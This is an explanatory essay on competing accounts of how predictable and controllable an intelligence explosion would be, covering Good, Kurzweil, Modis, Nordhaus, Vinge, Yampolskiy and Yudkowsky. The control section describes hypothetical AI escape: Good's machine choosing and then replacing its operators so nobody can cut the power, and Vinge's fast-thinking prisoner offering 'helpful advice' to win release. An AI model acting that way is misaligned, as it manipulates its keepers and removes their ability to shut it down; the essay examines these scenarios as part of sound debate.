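# Predictability and controllability of an intelligence explosion: competing accounts

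## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to predict or control one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and each cycle may be faster than the last. Mathematicians have discussed the idea since the 1940s. Researchers still disagree about how fast it would happen, whether anyone could predict its course, and whether people could keep control of it, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

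### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the intelligence explosion its name and its standard argument. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

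The idea had precursors. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, notes that John von Neumann came close to it in lectures in 1949. Von Neumann held that above a critical level of complexity, automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good (1962) had also imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it for a larger and more economical design.

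The first round of the argument is stronger than it may look. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then with the same time and materials it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. But an explosion needs many rounds, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit. The premises don't specify how large the later improvements are or how long they take. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements never stop, but their total never reaches twice the first one.

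This is why the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably". A machine that designs better machines need not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the loop. Good's reasoning makes the loop plausible, but we need evidence to know how strong the loop is.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they repeat the claim, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

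### What the words mean

Two definitions of an intelligence explosion are now in use. In the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

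Growth can meet either definition without meeting the other. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else about the curve. A decade of progress would then arrive every year, which is an explosion in the first sense but not in the second. A quantity on course to reach infinity in a hundred years would meet the second definition, but its growth might look ordinary for decades. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The model cannot describe what happens at the infinite point, and growth must follow some other pattern before then.

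The first definition is closer to what a society would experience, so "intelligence explosion" has that meaning in what follows. The definition is loose because it doesn't specify how many years of progress must fit into how few months, or how to measure progress. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made it precise. They focus on a software-driven explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. They do so because developers can put improved software to use almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years.

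People use "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. Ord applies it to any case of AI helping to make better AI, whether the AI does a small part of the work or all of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The broad sense is more useful here because it leaves open how strong the feedback loop is.

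In that broad sense the loop already exists, so an old speculation has become a practical question. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. The speed of takeoff is separate from its date. One forecaster may expect human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence twenty years later, while another may expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence within a month.

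### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute turns on the shape of a curve. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×4, then ×8, and so on) | Singular (infinite at year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 |
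| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is the special case in which that rate rises so fast that the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

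The last column has the lowest values for most of the period and catches up with the linear one only in year 4. It differs from the others in that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two and a half years, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The quantity reaches 50 at year 4.9 and 500 at year 4.99.

Ord stresses that rising growth rates alone do not imply a singularity. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would grow faster than exponentially but still have a finite value at every date. Much of the economic modelling obscures this because it uses a family of equations in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

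A claim that AI progress is "exponential" means little unless we know what was measured, because the choice of scale affects the kind of growth we see. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves. Both descriptions are correct. The choice of scale can also create or remove super-exponential growth. It matters less for singular growth, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But a score with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, cannot go to infinity.

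### What one might predict

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, and he was wrong. He also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Nobody has built one that clearly meets his definition, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so that guess looks sound. He declined to guess how later machines would work, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

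Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can be about different things. The most familiar are about when it will start, which is hard to define because a smooth acceleration has no obvious first day. Others are about its speed. Two people who agree on the start date can disagree about whether society will then have ten years to adapt or ten weeks.

A third thing to predict is what the resulting systems would do and by what means. The difficulty here is different because the systems would be more capable than the forecaster. A good trend line for capability does not help predict their behaviour.

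The last is the level at which growth stops. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an explosion short of the limits of intelligence itself, which discussions often assume it would reach: the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, gaps in the available training data, or some flaw in the system that started the process. An explosion that stalled at one of these might produce systems far less capable than the near-omniscient ones people often imagine, and two explosions could stop at different levels.

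### What one might control

Control divides in a similar way. One can try to control a system's goals, so that it pursues what people want it to pursue. Good favored this approach before he used the phrase "intelligence explosion". In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

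One can instead try to limit what a system can do, by confining it, monitoring it or keeping the ability to shut it off. Muehlhauser's timeline includes two early arguments against this approach. Good argued in 1970 that a machine might recommend its own operators, choose ones who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots, leaving nobody to cut the power. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked his readers in 1993 to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that, given enough years, such a prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their release. Both arguments assume a system that is already far more capable than its keepers and would try to escape. They are weaker objections to confining less capable systems, or to using confinement as a backup to well-chosen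 goals.

The remaining option is to control the pace of development. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses at set levels. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare such limits, along with ways to verify that companies and countries keep to them. Pacing gives researchers time to work on goals and confinement, and everyone else time to adjust, but it does not make any system safe by itself.

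Each kind of control needs a different kind of prediction. Containing a system requires anticipating how it might escape, which is hardest when the system is smarter than the people containing it. People who have given a system the right goals don't need to predict its next move. A government that wants to set the pace of an explosion needs to know roughly when to act. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, so officials must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

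### Three schools, and two that they leave out

For a long time, people discussed all of this under the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky (2007), an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the word covered three distinct schools of thought. He separated a modest core claim from a strong one for each school.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology helps people develop more technology. Change therefore speeds up, and people who expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have already seen will underestimate it. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

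Vinge's event horizon thesis holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind and much stranger. The strong form adds that predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining "Singularity" in this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge notes that von Neumann had used the word earlier, but apparently to mean ordinary progress that keeps accelerating, while Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to it.

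The third school, the intelligence explosion, is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this view, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

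Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical trend in computing power through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors would outpace the old trend. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because nobody can predict a surge if the future beyond superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

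Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the schools make claims about different things. Kurzweil mainly forecasts dates, Vinge mainly doubts that we can foresee what superhuman minds would do, and Yudkowsky's thesis is about how fast and how far intelligence would increase. A person could consistently accept a trend-based date for human-level AI and think the behaviour of its successors unforeseeable. The dispute over speed remains, since progress cannot both continue smoothly along the old curve and break suddenly from it.

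Gradualists do not fit into Yudkowsky's scheme. They accept that AI will speed up its own development, but expect the effects to spread over years and across many companies and countries, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest. One of the futures Anthropic describes is somewhat similar. In it, AI does most of the development work and the gains compound, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

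It also leaves out the sceptic, who thinks that the loop will die out or never fully close. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible, list frictions that could support the sceptic's view. Research may need ever more labour for the same rate of progress. Computing power for experiments and data for training may both run short. A few tasks that are hard to automate could hold up all the others, and training runs that take months limit how often the loop can repeat. Gradualists can point to the same frictions, but they expect them to slow the process rather than stop it.

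## The case for extrapolating exponential trends

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the school of accelerating change, began studying trends to time his own products. He explains in Edge's *The Singularity* that an inventor with a working device can still fail if the market isn't ready for it. He therefore built models of how computers and related technologies develop, and later used them to forecast AI.

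### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, blames most bad forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view of progress. This view comes naturally because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimates that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

In Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each stage of technology helps people build the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which raises the growth rate further. Progress within any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. He argues that when one paradigm stalls, inventors turn to another, so a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential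 growth.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the points curve upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

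Kurzweil attributes the curve's smoothness to competition among many projects, each adding a small improvement that somebody will pay for. In his own speech-recognition business, the three surviving firms stayed close in quality, and others that fell behind closed. The curve can't be used to predict which company or device will succeed, but one firm's failure hardly affects the total. This reasoning is weaker for a technology that depends on a few very large projects, because a single delay or breakthrough can then shift the whole curve.

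### The dates and the record

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He set out both dates in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and kept them in its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

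Kurzweil bases these predictions on an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In the 2001 essay, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Extending his curve, he finds that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. He points out that large errors in the estimate hardly matter. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the date by only ten years.

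Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone would not be intelligent. He thought the most promising source of the software was the brain, which researchers would scan in ever finer detail and then copy. In his 2005 book, he predicted a good working model of the brain in the mid-2020s and, in 2029, a machine that could pass for human in conversation. The 2045 date has a looser basis. He chose it because he expected new computing capacity by then to be about a billion times that of all human brains, but nothing special happens to the curve in that year.

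Kurzweil's record so far is mixed. He expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. The Yale economist William Nordhaus reports in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the fastest machine of 2016 ran at 93 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, after growth of 82% a year since 2007. By a rough calculation from these figures, the fastest machine of 2010 had about an eighth of the power Kurzweil predicted. Supercomputers reached his target around 2013, and a three-year error is small for a trend of this kind.

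Kurzweil did worse on particular products. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would project images straight onto the retina and provide full-immersion virtual reality. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects that many of his forecasts have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. He also seems to have misjudged the route to AI. Today's systems came from training neural networks on large amounts of text, which he listed as a possibility, not from copying a scanned brain. So even if something like human-level AI arrives near 2029, it will support his curve more than his account of how researchers would build it.

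### A double exponential

Kurzweil's model relates computing power per dollar, V, to knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dV/dt = kV, which is ordinary exponential growth. In this model, then, using computers to design better computers is not enough to explain the faster-than-exponential growth in his data.

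He gets the bend by adding spending on computing to the model. If that spending also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending times V, then the growth rate of V itself rises exponentially, which makes V's growth double-exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains an error. It simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which accelerates less, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and so does the curve he fitted to the data.) The acceleration therefore depends on rising spending. If spending levelled off, the model would return to a plain exponential.

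One can also write a double exponential as a pure feedback loop, dA/dt = kA log A, where A is the technology's capability. Substituting x = log A gives dx/dt = kx, so log A grows exponentially. Ord uses this equation as his main example of super-exponential growth without a singularity.

A quantity that doubles once a year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. If the number of doublings per year instead starts at one and rises by 10% annually, the ten years contain 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + … ≈ 15.9 doublings, and the quantity grows about 63,000-fold. In Kurzweil's own fitted curve, the doublings per year rise by only about 1.2% annually, which would turn 1,024-fold into roughly 1,500-fold, so over a decade his double exponential is hard to tell apart from a single one.

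Kurzweil has consistently rejected the idea that progress will reach infinity on some date. In the essay he writes that growth rates stay finite and that the Singularity looks like a break only to people with present-day minds. He defended the double exponential again in 2003 in *Singularity Math Trialogue*, an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. But the finite curve depends on his assumptions as well as his data. He assumed that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), and called this conservative because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. A strong enough link between the two would make the curve reach infinity at a finite date.

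### Control by merging

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than stay in charge by supervising them from outside. He wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that the belief that people can switch the machines off is an illusion. He predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream will first scan the brain and later extend it, so that people themselves become the superintelligent beings and civilization stays human.

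He also expects control to be spread widely. Tens of thousands of projects are making machines more intelligent, each for its own economic reasons, and he thought that stopping them would mean repealing capitalism. In his 2005 book, he argues that the resulting intelligence will be embedded in society and reflect its values, so the best protection is to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance. He accepts narrower safeguards too, including regulation, technical defences against particular dangers, and refusing to develop certain applications. He cites computer viruses as a hopeful precedent, since they copy themselves but have done far less harm than early warnings suggested.

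The trend data give little support to any of this. They measure the price of computing, and a steady fall in that price does not imply that brain implants will keep up with AI. By Kurzweil's own account, biological thinking is at a standstill while machine thinking grows double-exponentially, so the biological part of a merged mind would soon do a negligible share of the thinking. The person would then keep control only if the machine part had the right goals. People who chose not to merge would depend on superhuman minds, which Kurzweil expects to use a trivial part of their capacity to grant those people's wishes. The law of accelerating returns gives no reason to think that such minds would want to help.

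### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis collected the historical milestones that Kurzweil used in the opening of his 2005 book, and he rejects the conclusion Kurzweil drew from them. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Natural growth follows the logistic curve

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth depends on both how much has already happened and how much room remains. Well before the midpoint, the curve is nearly identical to an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the example of cumulative oil production in the United States. An exponential fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does, but it fits worse and worse as one adds later years.

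Modis also doubts that the upward bend in Kurzweil's computing data reflects a law. Calculations per dollar combine two trends, rising performance and falling cost, and he thinks each is logistic. Dividing performance by cost can produce a curve that resembles a double exponential for a while, or one that grows more slowly than a plain exponential.

Kurzweil replies that an S-curve describes a single paradigm, and that a new paradigm takes over before the old one flattens. He accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit, but puts it beyond this century. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which must flatten too. He is probably right, but his argument doesn't establish when that will happen. Modis's work on world population shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to twentieth-century data gives a ceiling of about 9 billion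 people, while fitting one to the past two thousand years gives 1.75 trillion. Progress in AI could follow an S-curve and still pass far beyond human intelligence before levelling off.

Modis locates the ceiling using the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point where an exponential seems to take off. He concludes from his examples that growth after the knee is limited to a factor of less than 100, or at most about 14 in his later paper. But he also shows that an exponential has no knee, because the point where it seems to take off changes with the scale of the graph, so the limit depends on a subjective judgement. Logistic forecasts can also fail badly. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at about a third of the population, but it is now well over half.

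Modis's criticism of the milestones is stronger. Kurzweil used lists of major events, from the Big Bang to the internet, to show that such events come ever closer together. Modis, who compiled the lists, says they were not all independent. He had supplied the dates for one and guessed all of another, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as another source. People also remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make milestones seem to get closer together even if the pace of change were constant.

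Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his original study, reports that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and related fields. The failed predictions are only weak evidence against extrapolating the milestones, because what qualifies as a milestone is a matter of judgment. They provide little evidence about computing power, which people can measure without a list of milestones.

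### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus asks whether fast progress in computing would speed up growth across the economy. He defines a singularity as occurring when economic growth passes 20% a year. People need physical goods such as food, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, producers shift towards computers as they get cheaper. The growing economy then produces more computers, which speeds up growth further. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

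In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity at 1.25, holds labour constant and lets the productivity of capital rise by 10% a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years. He worked out which signs should appear beforehand and looked for them in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
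|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable difference | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in the ratio of capital to output since 1960 | Negative |
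| Rising share of information capital in all capital | An increase, especially in intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His results are good evidence that half a century of exponential progress in computing had not made the economy accelerate by the mid-2010s. This weakens any argument that infers faster change in general directly from cheaper chips.

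Nordhaus's results are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the data predate today's AI systems and AI research could speed up a great deal before national accounts registered it. The waiting times of a century also come from extending slow trends at their past rate, although in Nordhaus's model those trends speed up as the singularity approaches. Kurzweil would call this the intuitive linear view. His point that exponential growth looks flat in its early stages fits the simulation well, but it is also a convenient reply, since a flat line would then support him and his critics equally.

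### From computing power to benchmarks

Kurzweil had to infer future intelligence from the price of hardware, but forecasters can now test AI systems directly. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the computing power used in training and the benchmark scores of leading models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Forecasters extend these trends much as Kurzweil did his. The newer measures are closer to what people want to know, but they cover only a few years, whereas his covered a century.

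To extend such a trend through an intelligence explosion, one must assume something about who does the research. An equation that Ord takes from the economist Charles Jones helps to show what:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A can stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms and L for the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If labour grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a research workforce that grows by 20% a year, algorithms improve by 10% a year. This steady exponential trend depends on a steadily growing workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, A would rise by only a fixed amount each year.

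Once AI systems do the research, the amount of labour depends on the number of chips and the quality of the AI. The old trend continues at the same rate only if AI labour grows as fast as the human workforce did; slower growth would bend the curve down and faster growth would bend it up. Extending the trend also assumes that spending on chips keeps rising and that the benchmark still measures the same ability when the systems are far more capable.

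Kurzweil's partial answer is that machines have been taking over the work all along. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and now leave many of the details to computers. His curve already includes the effect of that change, and he expects the curve to keep accelerating when technology takes full control of its own development. But partial automation may be a poor guide to full automation. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Kurzweil's century of data includes many steps of partial automation in computer design but no case of full automation.

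## The case that superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge uses the same kind of evidence as Kurzweil, the steady improvement of computer hardware, to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive. Once it arrives, he writes, "our models must be discarded". This view is called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

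### Why forecasts would fail

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI theory, quotes Vinge's account of how he first met the problem of foreseeing superhuman intelligence while writing fiction. He never wrote the story he thought important, which was about the first person with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build one, but to show a superhuman mind solving a problem, they would need a solution that no person would have thought of.

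Forecasters have the same difficulty. They usually ask what they would do as a government, a company or an inventor, or they extend a trend that such actors produced. Both methods assume the actors are about as intelligent as the forecaster. Once smarter actors drive events, the outcome depends on ideas the forecaster would not have had.

Vinge argued by analogy that superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen. Natural selection solves problems by trying out designs in the world, while people can try out possibilities in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals, and he thought this would take more than speed. A mind like ours running very fast would be only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a human insight in a thousand years. His thesis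 is mainly about "strong" superhumanity, a difference in the quality of thought, which he admitted was hard to describe.

In his 1998 collection of comments, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the analogy, arguing that a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, even if slowly. A goldfish can't understand people even in this way, so its ignorance of us is weak evidence that we would be as ignorant of superhuman minds.

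In his reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a weaker one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. In a later message in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge kept to the milder wording in his notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he described the future after the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable". Yudkowsky's phrase for the strong event horizon claim, "absolutely unpredictable", therefore overstates the position Vinge was prepared to argue for.

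### The date and the warning signs

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range with about four years left. This forecast is consistent with his thesis because human researchers and investors would do most of the work leading up to the event.

He also listed signs to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would spread faster. He thought ideas already took only about eighteen months to enter the culture, down from decades, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If the Singularity was not coming, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Nordhaus's supercomputer figures show that progress did not level off then.

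In 1998, Vinge added a sign about software. One possible barrier was that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that large systems kept collapsing under their own complexity. He would bet on that barrier if engineers continued to design software deterministically, but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology. Today's neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit the second description well. His forecast of how AI would develop was good, but it is weak evidence for a runaway, since a method that gets past one barrier can still meet another.

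Vinge was much less confident about predicting the event itself. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. A forecaster could therefore predict the correct decade and still have no warning immediately before the event.

### Vinge on control

Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity. He believed each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

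Vinge was just as doubtful about confinement. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that five years of planning for the prisoner take less than three minutes of the jailers' time. This requires only weak superhumanity, meaning a mind that is faster than a human's but not otherwise better. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building rules into such a system as well as confining it. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the system clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This argument depends on developers' incentives, and it would be weaker if they could agree on the rules or if the rules reduced performance only slightly.

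He saw more hope in choosing how the change began. Alongside AI research, he recommended amplifying human intelligence through better interfaces, computer networks, and teams of people and machines. This seemed easier to him because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. It also seemed safer because people would take part in the change and their successors would remember their human roots.

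By the end of the essay, though, Vinge was no longer sure that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building a machine intelligence. People evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person. Amplifying only a few people would create a sinister elite. A mind that kept growing might eventually feel little sympathy for the person it had once been. He concluded only that amplification might give people more options.

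All of this advice depends on some foresight. Preferring one starting point to another makes sense only if people can tell something about where each leads, and the strong form of the thesis rules that out.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to turn Vinge's intuition into a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

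1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict all of its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no person can accurately predict all of its decisions.

The proof rules out predicting every decision a system makes, which implies only that at least one will be missed. Someone could foresee 99 of a system's next 100 decisions without contradicting the proof, although the missed decision might be the one that mattered. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

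Step 4 also needs qualification. A person could predict a program's next move by following its code with pencil and paper for a thousand years, without being as smart as the program in any useful sense. So could someone who runs a second copy and reads off the answer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore says that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With these qualifications, the argument establishes that a person relying on their own thinking, in the time available, cannot reliably foresee everything a smarter system will decide.

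The choices of a more intelligent system can be hard to predict, as game-playing programs illustrate. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know which move their system would choose each turn. But unpredictability is not unique to superior intelligence, because a system less able than a person can also be surprising if it searches among options that people handle badly.

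Yampolskiy then concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", and he reuses the proof in his broader argument about control, *On Controllability of AI* (2020). This conclusion needs another premise, that nobody can be certain a system is safe without foreseeing each of its actions. Engineers often do without such foresight. For example, they can show that a sorting program will always put a list in order without knowing which lists it will receive. Arbital makes a similar point about an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself, which must approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. The proof does not settle the much harder question of whether anyone could guarantee safety in this way for a superintelligence acting in the open world.

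### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can name a smarter agent's exact moves, but he denies that this leaves us ignorant of what will happen. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better consists of a prediction that Kasparov will probably win.

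He also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", in which we become less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result as the agent becomes more capable.

Beliefs about the result of a chess game need not come from beliefs about the moves, as Arbital shows with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

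If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, so your chances of winning are worse than you thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a poor one drawn at random, so your chances are better. A perfect reasoner could work out the whole game from each player's probable moves, but people can't, so knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win gives them information that their list of probabilities leaves out.

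This kind of prediction depends on a system adjusting its actions to reach a particular result, not on high intelligence. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets us predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

### When the goals are unknown

Yudkowsky says that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". In the airport example, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. If he doubts that his friend wants him to catch the flight, his friend's skill is much less reassuring.

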